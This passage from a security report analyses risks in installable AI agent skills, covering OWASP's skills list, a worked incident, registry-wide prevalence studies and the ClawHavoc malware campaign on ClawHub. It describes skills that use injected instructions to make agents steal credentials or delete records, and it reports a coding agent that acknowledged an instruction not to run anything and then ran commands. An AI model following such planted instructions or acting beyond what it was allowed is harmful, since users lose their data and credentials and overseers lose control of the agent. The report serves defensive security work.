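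Metadata (AST04) matters more for skills because an agent initially sees only a skill's name and description. An author can use a well-known company's name without permission, and the agent may choose the skill because of it. Some formats also let authors declare permissions or a risk level. OWASP gives the examples of a skill that declares no network access but has a script that connects to an outside address, and a destructive skill that its author rated safe.

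For excessive permissions (AST03), the same draft describes a skill that should only read database records. A prompt injection causes the agent to delete some records, and the host allows this because it checks whether the agent may use the database tool but not whether the action fits the user's purpose. The attack works only if the database account has permission to delete records, so a read-only account would prevent it.

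External instructions (AST05) have no close counterpart in package security. A lockfile records the exact version of each package a software project uses, but a skill has no equivalent record for a web page it directs the agent to read. If the author edits the page after the review, agents follow the new text even though the skill's files and hash haven't changed. Pinning the skill doesn't protect against such edits unless someone also pins the page.

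Isolation (AST06) is difficult because agents need broad access to be useful. Sandboxing a skill's scripts is also not enough, because the skill's written instructions can still influence the model, which may have other tools outside the sandbox. The limits have to apply to those tools as well.

AST07 covers both installing harmful updates and missing security fixes. Pinning a skill to one version keeps out harmful updates but also blocks the fixes. OWASP's June draft recommends subscribing to registries' security advisories, but Adversa AI says no advisory feed for skills exists. Until one does, somebody has to check each skill's source for fixes. Some agents also reload a skill as soon as its files change, so an update can take effect during a session.

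Poor scanning (AST08) results from the use of ordinary language in skills. A scanner can search a script for a known command, but an author can word the same request to an agent in many ways, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Governance (AST09) often fails because employees can install a skill by copying a folder, skipping the steps that would add a new program to the company's records. Some skills run inside a vendor-hosted assistant, where the company has no computer to scan. Adversa AI recommends looking for those skills by reviewing the access that users have granted to connected applications.

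AST10 arises because agent products use different metadata. OWASP's *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* gives the example of a skill marked as destructive. When someone moves the skill to a product with no field for that warning, the new product silently drops the warning. OWASP offers a browser tool that compares the old and new metadata and reports lost protections. OWASP has also proposed a Universal Skill Format to preserve them.

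Changing the model can also change a skill's risk, even if the skill and the agent product stay the same. As Adversa AI notes, resistance to prompt injection depends on the model, so a skill that was safe enough with one model may be exploitable with a weaker one. A company that switches to a cheaper model should repeat its tests.

### How the skills list relates to OWASP's other lists

OWASP's AI lists overlap, but each examines a different part of a system:

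- The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on language models.
- The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December, covers the behaviour of agents. Its entries, ASI01 to ASI10, include tool misuse and the hijacking of an agent's goal.
- The MCP Top 10 covers connections to tools.
- The Agentic Skills Top 10 covers the package that someone publishes and someone else installs.

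The closest link between the skills list and the agentic list is ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. Adversa AI found ASI04 in the published cross-references of seven of the ten skill entries, and recommends reading the skills list as a breakdown of it. A company that already tracks ASI04 can then replace one broad item with several specific checks. But not all skill risks come from the supply chain. For example, a skill that a company writes for its own staff can still have excessive permissions.

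Prompt injection is LLM01 in the LLM list. Adversa AI explains that this entry assumes the hostile text arrives in data that an application retrieves while running. The instructions in a malicious skill instead arrive when the user installs it. In *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, Mend.io summarises the list's 2026 edition as a shift from prevention to containment. Of the skill entries, AST03 and AST06 fit that approach best, since limited permissions and a sandbox reduce the harm after the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

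Entry numbers alone don't reliably connect the lists. OWASP's June draft links both AST03 and AST06 to Excessive Agency, a risk in the LLM list, but numbers it LLM09 in one place and LLM08 in the other. Some security tools also still use the LLM list's 2025 edition. A report should therefore give each entry's name and year as well as its number.

### Worked example: a weather skill that reads stored keys

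Suppose a sales manager installs a weather skill from a public registry so that her agent can add forecasts to travel plans. The skill needs only a city, a date and a key for one weather service, but its script opens the file where the agent stores all its keys, including those for email and the customer database. OWASP's June draft uses a similar case to illustrate AST03.

The engineer finds that the script ran directly on the manager's laptop, and that the skill's metadata had declared access only to the weather service. The registry had not verified the publisher, but its scanner had passed the skill, and the manager took that as approval. The company had no record of the installation. The skill had not changed since the manager installed it and referred to no outside documents. The logs do not show whether any keys left the laptop.

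The engineer should first disable the skill and replace every key in the file, because she cannot rule out theft. She can then use the list to identify what allowed the incident:

| Entry | Evidence | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| AST03 Over-Privileged Skills | The script could read every key, although it needed only one. | Give the skill a key for the weather service alone, and block its access to the shared file. |
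| AST06 Weak Isolation | The script ran with the same access as the agent. | Run it in a sandbox that contains only the files and network access it needs. |
| AST04 Insecure Metadata | The skill read a file that its metadata did not mention. | Test skills in a sandbox, and reject any that exceed their declared access. |
| AST02 Supply Chain Compromise | The registry could not establish who published the skill. | Restrict installation to an internal catalogue of skills from verified publishers. |
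| AST08 Poor Scanning | The scanner passed the skill, and the manager treated the result as approval. | Add a test of the skill's behaviour, and make a person responsible for the decision. |
| AST09 No Governance | The company does not know who else installed the skill. | Search for other copies, create an inventory and name someone who can remove a skill everywhere. |

It is still unclear whether AST01 applies, because a careless author might have loaded the whole file to find the weather key. If the engineer finds that the script sent other keys to an unrelated address, she should add AST01, report the publisher and check the company's other skills from the same source.

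AST05 and AST10 do not apply, because the skill used no outside document and nobody had moved it from another product. AST07 would apply if the script had begun reading the key file after an automatic update. In that case, pinning the original version would have blocked the change.

The engineer needs to fix both AST03 and AST06. A sandbox that includes the shared key file would still let the script read every key, and moving the keys without adding a sandbox would still let the script access the manager's other files. Recording the incident only as ASI04 would identify the outside skill as a problem but would not show that either fix is needed.

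### Why one incident gets several labels

Six or perhaps seven labels apply to the weather incident because the entries describe different kinds of things. AST01 is an attack, while AST03 and AST06 are weaknesses that attackers can exploit or that can lead to accidents. AST08 and AST09 are missing or inadequate controls, which cause no harm on their own.

The overlap helps investigators notice several repairs, but it makes the list a poor basis for statistics. In a company with no inventory, nearly every incident will qualify for AST09, whatever its cause. A rise in AST08 labels could mean that scanners are getting worse, or that investigators have started checking what the scanner reported. A company that wants to compare incidents should record the main cause separately from the controls that failed.

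Organisations can also classify the same case differently. OWASP's June draft classifies as AST01 a few lines of instructions that make an agent steal a login key. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, assigns essentially the same example to AST04. Both labels are defensible, because the draft's AST04 included instructions hidden from human reviewers, but the two organisations' totals would not be comparable.

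Labels in scanner reports need careful reading. Xygeni's *Skill / agent instruction surface*, documentation for a commercial scanner, gives four labels to findings about files that contain instructions for agents: LLM01, ASI01, AST01 and AST05. It rates the severity of these findings as "info". An AST01 label on such a finding means that harmful instructions could appear in the file, not that the scanner found a malicious skill.

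OWASP also maps each entry to layers of MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's seven-layer model of agent systems, but some of these mappings are too broad to help an investigator much in locating a fault. The June draft maps AST01 to five of the seven layers, and it maps at least eight of the ten entries to the security and compliance layer.

### Are these just package-security problems?

Mend.io argues that nine of the ten entries are supply chain problems the software industry has already solved for packages. Its examples include malicious publishers, misleading package names, unsigned updates and missing inventories. It treats AST05 as the exception because existing tools cannot pin the outside text that a skill may follow.

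Because skills resemble software packages, a company that already verifies publishers, pins packages and keeps an internal catalogue can extend those controls to skills. Building a separate system would cost more and could leave gaps between the two.

However, Mend.io's own analysis shows that the nine problems are only partly solved. Signing and reputation checks carry over, but scanners have no code signature to match in malicious prose. Limited credentials also carry over, but hosts check permissions when an agent calls a tool without establishing why it made the call. Poor scanning (AST08) is one of the nine supposedly solved problems, yet Mend.io argues in the same post that skill scanners are easy to evade and that the industry should not depend on them.

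AST06 does not fit the argument well either. Isolation limits the damage any skill can do, even one from a trusted colleague. A company could verify every publisher and pin every file and still give a badly written skill access to all its customer records.

Mend.io recommends enforcing the controls in code repositories, where companies already review changes and where its own products operate. Repository checks cover skills stored with a project's code but would miss a skill that an employee copied into a personal folder. Mend.io acknowledges part of this gap by recommending login and access records as a way to find skills inside hosted assistants.

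The best argument for a separate list of skill risks is that existing security tools can each miss part of a skill. Adversa AI explains that package security is designed for code that can be hashed, signed and compared, while defences against prompt injection are designed for hostile text that arrives as data during a task. A skill is text that the user deliberately installed. The team responsible for packages may check only the skill's scripts, and the team responsible for the model may assume that an installed skill is trustworthy. A separate list gives both teams a reason to review the skill's instructions.

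Vendors have commercial interests on both sides of this argument. Companies like Mend.io benefit if skills resemble packages, because customers can then rely on their existing products, while companies selling specialised skill scanners benefit if skills seem new. Akamai calls skills a new class of attack surface and publishes its own list of ten threats. A buyer whose supplier claims to cover "the top 10" should ask which list that is and which controls the product provides for each entry.

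### Which entries matter most in real incidents

Adversa AI examined nine publicly documented incidents involving AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026. It found no malicious skill in any of them, and the agents were using legitimate tools. The damage included wiped drives, a deleted production database and an outage of about 13 hours that affected an Amazon Web Services service in one region. Adversa AI attributes these incidents to excessive authority and weak containment, the problems that AST03 and AST06 describe.

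In at least three of the nine incidents, the agent's permission system was switched on but failed. In one case, the agent acknowledged an instruction not to run anything and then ran commands. A company should therefore check that a control is enabled and test whether it actually blocks an action.

Nine incidents cannot establish how common malicious skills are. Thefts are less likely to appear in public cases because a skill that copies a password may leave no visible damage, while people quickly notice a deleted database. The sample also covers only coding agents. Adversa AI found that malicious skills from poorly checked registries were the recurring problem in incidents involving general-purpose agents, with the ClawHavoc campaign as the main example.

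If no skill contributed to the nine incidents, they are evidence about agent security in general. Some of OWASP's own evidence has the same problem. Under AST03, OWASP cites an agent that deleted large amounts of email after its user had asked it only to review her inbox, but it does not mention a skill. Under AST06, it cites more than 135,000 internet-exposed copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but an attacker may be able to take over an exposed copy without using a skill. The source of the figure is also unclear, since OWASP credits the security company SecurityScorecard, while Adversa AI and Mend.io credit its competitor Bitdefender.

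These cases still help set priorities, because limited permissions and isolation also reduce the damage a malicious skill can do. Adversa AI's scoring of 100 agents supports this. Whether an agent could execute tools and whether it did so in a sandbox explained 76% of the "blast radius", Adversa AI's term for how much damage a compromise could cause. This figure comes from Adversa AI's own scoring method and does not measure losses in actual incidents.

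Adversa AI recommends starting with an inventory, then adding isolation and limited credentials, then pinning, with scanning near the end. The company has an interest in this order because its free SecureClaw tool carries out the first steps for OpenClaw. The order is still sensible, because an inventory makes the other controls possible and isolation works even when a reviewer has misjudged a skill.

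AST01 and AST02 are immediate risks for a company whose staff install skills from public registries, so it should restrict those sources while it adds isolation. A company that uses only a few skills written by its own developers can spend more of its early effort on permissions, but it still needs to check what those skills install and which outside documents they have the agent read.

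## Estimating how many skills are dangerous

Several teams have scanned whole registries to find out how common dangerous skills are, but their reported rates range from 0.16% to 36.8%. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams counted different things. Before quoting one of these rates, a company should check whether it covers skills that a scanner flagged, skills with a real flaw, or skills whose authors meant harm.

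### Flagged, vulnerable and malicious

A scanner flags a skill when its contents match a rule or a language model judges them suspicious. Some skills are flagged by mistake, some are vulnerable, meaning they have a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and some are malicious, meaning their author intends harm. A person usually has to read the skill or watch it run to tell which it is.

A single scan can therefore support very different headlines. Snyk (2026), a security vendor, scanned 3,984 skills from the public registry ClawHub in early February, and used the results to promote its free scanner and its paid products. It reported three totals:

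- 1,467 skills (36.8%) had at least one security flaw of any severity.
- 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one critical flaw.
- 76 skills (1.9%) contained malicious payloads that human reviewers had confirmed.

The largest total includes many skills that do what their users expect. Snyk's scanner flagged 17.7% of skills for reading outside content and 8.7% for direct access to money. Both features deserve attention, but a news skill has to read web pages and an invoicing skill has to handle payments.

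Snyk's prompt injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills, and reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Snyk's headline instead claimed prompt injection in 36% of skills and "1467 Malicious Payloads", which overstates the confirmed malicious count 19-fold. The same scan is also the basis of *Technical Report* (2026), a longer paper from May, and of Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, which summarises it, so the three publications are one piece of evidence.

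### Where the 26.1% and 5.2% figures come from

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills from public code repositories. They removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. A rule-based scanner and a set of text classifiers picked out 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then assessed each candidate, and in the end 8,126 skills were flagged, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

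About half of those, 3,985 skills (12.8% of the total), had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying exact versions of the packages they use. Another 2,522 (8.1%) had ambiguous problems. The remaining 1,619 (5.2%) had high-severity patterns, which the paper describes as likely signs of malicious intent.

However, the researchers assigned severity to each type of pattern in advance, without judging the intent behind individual skills. For example, collecting keys from the agent's environment counts as high severity, although a legitimate skill may need a key to use its service. The team manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills and found clear signs of malice in only 23. The 5.2% is therefore a rate of warning signs and should not be reported as the share of malicious skills.

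OWASP credits the same two rates, 26.1% vulnerable and 5.2% likely malicious, to SkillSpector, a skill scanner from NVIDIA. They almost certainly come from Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose counts produce both rates exactly. Two teams using different scanners would be unlikely to match on both rates to a tenth of a percentage point. Even the same classifier, run three times on the same candidates, gave identical verdicts on only 94.5% of them. A risk assessment that cites both OWASP and the original paper should count them as one finding.

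*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues), a dataset from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, combines SkillSpector's results with evidence from VirusTotal and rule-based analysis for 67,453 skill versions. According to its abstract, it does not address how common malicious skills are.

### How many skills are confirmed malicious

A partly overlapping team went on to look for proof of malice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026. They narrowed these down in three steps:

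1. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 skills (4.4%) as candidates.
2. The team ran every candidate in a sandbox containing fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 showed suspicious behaviour, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside address.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

This gives a rate of 0.16%. The registries later removed all 157 skills.

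One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), which it built from a template that impersonated different brands. Without that publisher, the overall rate falls to 0.07%. The publisher may also explain why the confirmed rate was higher on skillsmp.com (0.19%) than on skills.rest (0.08%). Its anonymised label suggests that all 85 skills came from skillsmp.com. If so, the publisher more than doubled that site's rate, which would otherwise have been 0.07%.

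The 157 confirmed skills are a minimum, because the sandbox ran each skill for at most 60 seconds and could miss an attack that waits for a particular date or event. The researchers later checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% contained attacks the test had missed. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, it would add about 80 skills and raise the overall rate to 0.24%.

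Another 93.2% of the 413 contained dormant triggers, code that did not activate during the test. A dormant trigger does not prove malice, but if every skill with one were malicious, the overall rate of malicious skills would be about 4%. The study therefore provides a firm lower limit, but the true rate could be considerably higher.

Security vendors have published other counts, which are harder to turn into rates:

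- VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported in February that automated analysis of more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills had found hundreds to be malicious. Even 200 would be 6.6%, over three times the share that Snyk's reviewers confirmed that month.
- Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported in July that the antivirus company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* gives ESET's rate as 1 in 300 skills, or 0.33%.
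- VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an October analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. Submissions are not a random sample of a registry, because people may submit the skills they already distrust. The share of malicious skills among them would not be the share in a registry.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, covers a November report from the security company Acronis. The 575 is a count, and dividing it by the size of a registry on some other date would give a misleading rate.

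ESET's rate is the closest to the USENIX result. At that rate, a pool must hold at least 600,000 skills to contain "thousands" of malicious ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues found about 1.2 million skills when they refreshed their data later in 2026, which was 12.6 times as many as in January. The number of malicious skills can therefore grow quickly even if the rate stays the same.

### Flaws in ClawHub's skills

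In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied unintentional vulnerabilities rather than malicious skills. They collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and manually reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by their four main detectors. Their paper, published in November, is the best evidence so far on vulnerable skills because it reports how many of the flagged cases the review confirmed.

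| Flaw | Skills flagged | Skills confirmed | Confirmed share of ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package with a known flaw that the agent's input can reach | 1,555 | 47 | 0.10% |
| Code in the skill that can run an attacker's input as a command | 848 | 315 | 0.65% |
| A credential printed where the model can read it | 433 | 22 | 0.05% |
| A risky installation instruction in SKILL.md | 3,440 | about 910 (estimate) | 1.9% |

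381 skills (0.78%) had at least one of the first three flaws. This count is also a minimum, partly because the code scan covered only Python and JavaScript. After extending the scan to more types of JavaScript file, the team confirmed another 32 skills with exploitable code.

Li and colleagues could identify the exact package versions used by 3,128 skills. Of these skills, 1,555 used a version with a flaw already described in a public vulnerability database. That is 49.7% of the skills they could check but only 3.2% of all skills on ClawHub, so the result does not show that half of all skills have vulnerable packages.

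Of these 1,555 skills, 1,217 (78.3%) were out of date from the start, with at least one flaw that was public before the author published the skill. Those flaws had been public for a median of 676 days by then, and a fixed version of the package almost always existed. Ordinary packages, by contrast, tend to become vulnerable after release, when someone discovers a flaw.

Much of the problem comes from copied package lists. Five skill authors had published lists of every package on their own computers, and these lists accounted for 85.8% of the vulnerable Python package versions that authors had pinned exactly. One author put the same list into 40 skills.

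Six months later, 88.7% of the package warnings still applied. Authors had fixed only 1.7%, although 55% of the affected skills had received a new release. A recent update is therefore poor evidence that someone has maintained a skill's security.

**Risky installation instructions.** A skill can include an installer, a script that sets up the software the skill needs. The host does not run the installer automatically, but the model may carry out any installation command it finds in SKILL.md. An instruction is risky if, for example, it has the agent download a script and run it before anyone checks it.

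Li and colleagues estimate that about 40 skills had such an instruction in an installer, compared with 266 in the installation section of SKILL.md and 910 anywhere in that file. The SKILL.md counts are 6.6 to 22.8 times the installer count, so a company that scans only installers would miss most of these instructions. Simple text matching would flag too many files. It flagged 3,440 SKILL.md files, many because they contained a security warning or a placeholder for a password.

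**Exposed credentials.** If a script prints a password or key, it enters the model's context, and a later prompt injection could cause the model to disclose it. Li and colleagues' detector flagged 433 skills for possible leaks, but only 22 printed a real secret. Most of the others printed harmless values, such as a file path or a partly hidden key. A sample of less obvious cases suggests about 125 more leaks, which would raise the share of skills that leak credentials from 0.05% to 0.3%.

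Li and colleagues cite another team that found 352 leaks in 17,022 skills on a different registry, about 2 per 100 skills. That team ran the skills, and running them can reveal secrets that appear only during use.

Snyk's figure of over 280 skills that expose credentials comes from the 7.1% of ClawHub skills, or about 283, that it flagged for handling credentials insecurely. This category is broader than confirmed leaks and includes instructions for the agent to display a key, put one in a command or ask the user to share one. Snyk's separate detector for passwords and keys written directly into a skill flagged 10.9%, or about 434. Both are detection rates, so they are not directly comparable with the 22 confirmed leaks.

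### Which flaws an agent can reach

A flaw matters most if an attacker can reach it through the agent. Suppose an honest developer writes a travel skill that inserts an unchecked city name into a system command. An attacker sends the user an email with a command in the destination field. If the agent passes this text to the skill, the attacker's command could run with the user's access.

Li and colleagues first tested in a sandbox whether flaws could be exploited once hostile input had reached the skill. They exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code but none of 14 flaws in packages. A package may contain hundreds of functions, and a skill that never uses the faulty one does not expose it. In the wider review, agent input could reach the faulty function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills with vulnerable packages. Five of those 47 involved a type of flaw that the researchers considered especially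 relevant to agents, such as one that lets an attacker run code.

The team then tested 200 flagged skills by giving them to a live agent along with hostile content. The agent ran the attacker's command with 97 of them (48.5%), but usually the skill was not the cause. The agent had passed its request through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell ran the hostile text before the skill started. Of the 97 skills, 56 had no confirmed flaw in their code.

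To separate the two causes, the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks. When the agent ran the skills through the shell, 92 attacks worked again. When it started each skill directly and passed the input as plain text, only 10 worked, and all 10 skills involved had a confirmed flaw. Changing how the host starts skills would therefore have stopped most of these attacks, which fixing every vulnerable skill would not have done.

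Flaws in the skills' own code caused successful attacks in 10 of the 200 cases, or 5.0%. If the same rate held for all 848 flagged skills, about 42 would be exploitable in this way, or 0.09% of ClawHub. This estimate is rough because missing software stopped the attack in another 18 cases and the agent used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. In a small pilot, the larger GPT-4o refused input that was recognisably code but did not block values that looked like ordinary input. Current models may refuse more, but the risk from the shell depends mainly on how the host runs commands.

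Given these results, a company with a long list of scanner warnings should normally fix unsafe input handling in a skill's own code before it deals with old packages. Of 264 skills with confirmed code flaws, 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code, so a single successful command could steal a credential.

### Why the rates differ so much

The main results fall into a clear order when the rates are calculated from the original counts:

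| Study | Sample | What the team counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Li and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | Confirmed vulnerable | 381 of 48,682 | 0.78% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, February 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Flagged, high severity | 1,619 of 31,132 | 5.2% |
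| Snyk | ClawHub, February 2026 | Flagged, critical | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Flagged, any severity | 8,126 of 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, February 2026 | Flagged, any severity | 1,467 of 3,984 | 36.8% |

The highest rate is about 230 times the lowest. Snyk's results alone account for much of this gap, because its rate for any flaw is 19 times its rate for confirmed malice in the same sample. The remaining factor of 12 is the ratio between two rates of confirmed malicious skills, 1.9% and 0.16%.

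Differences between the registries probably explain part of that remaining difference. Skills.rest and skillsmp.com mainly index code already in public repositories, whereas anyone with a week-old GitHub account could upload skills directly to ClawHub. Timing also mattered, since attackers were targeting ClawHub in early February with campaigns such as ClawHavoc. The number of new skills had risen from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500.

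The teams also confirmed that skills were malicious in different ways. Liu, Chen and colleagues required suspicious behaviour during a short test, whereas Snyk's reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in the skills' instructions. Snyk also counted copies under different names separately, and one account had published more than 40 skills with the same pattern. No team applied both methods to the same skills, so we can't tell how much each difference affected the estimates.

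### A random skill and a popular skill

In early 2026, between about 1 in 630 and 1 in 52 skills in a public registry were confirmed malicious, depending on the registry and the month. Both figures could be too low because reviewers checked only skills that a scanner had flagged. Neither is a reliable estimate for today because registries have since removed many malicious skills and gained many new ones.

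Even a low rate of malicious skills matters to an organisation that installs many skills. If a share *p* of skills is malicious and staff choose *n* at random, the chance of installing at least one malicious skill is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 skills, this is about 8% at the lower rate and 62% at the higher one. Staff do not choose at random, so these figures mainly illustrate how quickly small risks add up when nobody restricts where skills come from.

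Registry-wide rates count every skill equally, including those nobody uses, but people are more likely to install popular ones. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on another registry, skills.sh. This is mildly reassuring, but Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid flagging widely used legitimate skills, so the result partly reflects that tuning. Even without the tuning, finding none in a sample of 100 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

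Popularity appears to offer little protection against honest mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, compared with 46.1% from less popular ones. Both rates exceed the study's overall 26.1%, so the comparison must cover only a subset of the skills. Li and colleagues, who counted confirmed flaws, found that vulnerable skills were slightly more popular. Their 381 vulnerable skills had a median of 1,154 downloads, against 1,041 for ClawHub as a whole. Six months later, 83% of the vulnerable skills were still available.

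A popular skill can also turn malicious after people trust it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, the security research group that found them, linked one family of these skills to 1.7 million downloads. Automated copying inflates download counts, so the number of victims may be far smaller. A high count suggests that many people have obtained some version of a skill, but buyers should still check the version they are about to install.

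## Checking publishers and registries

To decide whether to trust a skill, reviewers usually start by checking who published it and which registry lists it. In early 2026, neither check gave users much protection on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers used a handful of accounts to publish hundreds of malicious skills under familiar names.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

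The two original reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, from a Chinese antivirus maker, gives this timeline for 2026:

- **27 January:** The first malicious skill appears, posing as a trading bot. Three more follow over the next two days.
- **31 January:** Seven accounts publish 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu.
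- **1 February:** The security company Koi discloses the campaign and names it.
- **3 February:** An advisory on GitHub announces that maintainers have removed the skills by hand.
- **5 February:** Antiy counts 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Some are still available.

Most of the skills had professional-looking documentation telling users that they had to install another program, which was malware, before the skill would work. On Macs the malware was usually Atomic Stealer, which Koi (2026) says criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, documents and the keys used to log in to other computers. On Windows, the malware could record keystrokes. A skill outside the main campaign posed as a weather tool and stole the file where OpenClaw kept its keys, much like the weather skill in the earlier worked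 example.

The attackers relied heavily on names people already trusted. Koi found 57 skills posing as YouTube utilities, 17 posing as connections to Google Workspace and 29 with names resembling ClawHub's own command-line tool. Others imitated Yahoo Finance or the cryptocurrency wallet Phantom. The publisher behind over half the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed on two sites other than ClawHub also imitated brands.

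The reported totals look like a campaign that tripled in four days and then shrank, but they measure different things:

| Date (2026) | Source | What it counted | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | Skills listed on ClawHub, 2,857 in all | 341 |
| 2 February | VirusTotal | Skills from hightower6eu that it had analysed | 314 |
| 5 February | Antiy | Packages in ClawHub's upload history | 1,184 |
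| 16 February | Koi | Running total as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills | 824 |

Antiy's count includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, whereas Koi could find only those still listed when it scanned. Antiy also counted malicious skills of every kind. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to ClawHavoc and treated the other six as separate, though two of those six appear in Antiy's timeline. The figure of 1,184 is therefore accurate for malicious skills in ClawHub's history, but OWASP's March text probably overstates the campaign by calling them "1,184 ClawHavoc skills".

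The number of victims is unknown. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Koi's report has neither figure, and Antiy's campaign statistics cover packages and downloads, so a risk assessment should not rely on Tencent's numbers without further evidence.

The 12 accounts may belong to fewer than 12 attackers, since one person can run several, and Antiy says the relationships between them need more analysis. PolySwarm, another security vendor, says some accounts may originally have belonged to other people. If so, even an account with a long and honest history could have been used in the campaign.

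The removal was incomplete. On 5 February, 60 packages from one account were still available and had 14,285 downloads in total. Deleting a listing also does not protect people who have already installed the skill, so Antiy advised users to remove the malicious skills and replace every credential connected to OpenClaw.

### What ClawHub did not check

In January, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. ClawHub did not verify who owned the account or whether a skill called "Google Workspace" had any connection to Google, and it did not scan uploads automatically.

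The age requirement only makes an attacker wait a week or find an older account. A limit on uploads would have been more useful against this campaign, because two accounts supplied 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, or 90%. Few honest authors would publish 354 skills in a day, and a registry can detect that volume without examining the skills.

Basic malware scanning would have been less effective than checking the publisher. When VirusTotal examined one of the fake Yahoo Finance skills, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code and the malware was stored elsewhere. Checking the publisher would have raised doubts about that skill.

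### How ClawHub's rules have changed

ClawHub first added a reporting button. It automatically hides any skill that three different users report, which helps only after people have noticed a problem. Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill and rescan it daily. These scans ran after publication, and OpenClaw warned that they were "not a silver bullet".

The warning proved correct. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks (which sells Koi's product), found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two posed as assistants for the charting service TradingView and copied ClawHavoc's method. One of these two had passed ClawHub's audit. A server from the original campaign was still in use more than three months after Koi's disclosure. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

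ClawHub's current rules are considerably stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub checks that the publisher is allowed to use the chosen account name, then blocks each new release from being found in search or installed until automated security checks pass. If the checks time out or keep failing, the release stays unpublished. Each release also has its own permanent version record, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*.

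OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits publishers from bulk publishing near-identical skills, switching accounts to avoid a ban and falsely claiming affiliation. ClawHub checks daily for signs of publisher abuse and can automatically ban an account if the signs persist after a warning, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Publishers also cannot label their skills with topics such as "official" or "verified".

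But ClawHub is still open to almost anyone. OpenClaw's July guide, *ClawHub*, says that uploading requires a GitHub account "old enough to pass the upload gate" but does not say how old that is. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* explains how a company whose name someone else has taken can ask staff to intervene by submitting evidence such as control of its web domain, but the company has to notice the imitation first.

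*About skills.sh*, from the web hosting company Vercel, explains that Vercel's skills.sh directory indexes every public skill that ships through its command-line tool, and that three security companies audit the indexed skills. Users see the audit results before installing, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*.

| | ClawHub, January 2026 | ClawHub, November 2026 | skills.sh |
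|---|---|---|---|
| How a skill gets in | Anyone with a week-old GitHub account uploads it | Anyone with an old enough GitHub account uploads it | The directory indexes public skills that ship through its tool |
| Security checks | None automatic | Automated checks before release | Routine audits of indexed skills |
| Skills found malicious | Maintainers remove them by hand | ClawHub does not publish them | Hidden from search, but available by direct link with a warning |
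| Evidence of origin | Account name | Account name, with a process for disputes | Source repository and organisation |

Skills.sh completely excludes a skill only if it fails all three partner audits. A skill that fails two could remain listed, so users should read all three results. ClawHub checks skills in advance, which gives better protection against those its scanners can recognise, while skills.sh links to the source repository, which gives a reviewer more to investigate.

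### What identity checks prove

Registries and publishers can provide several kinds of evidence about a skill's origin. Each kind is narrow in scope, and none establishes that the skill is safe.

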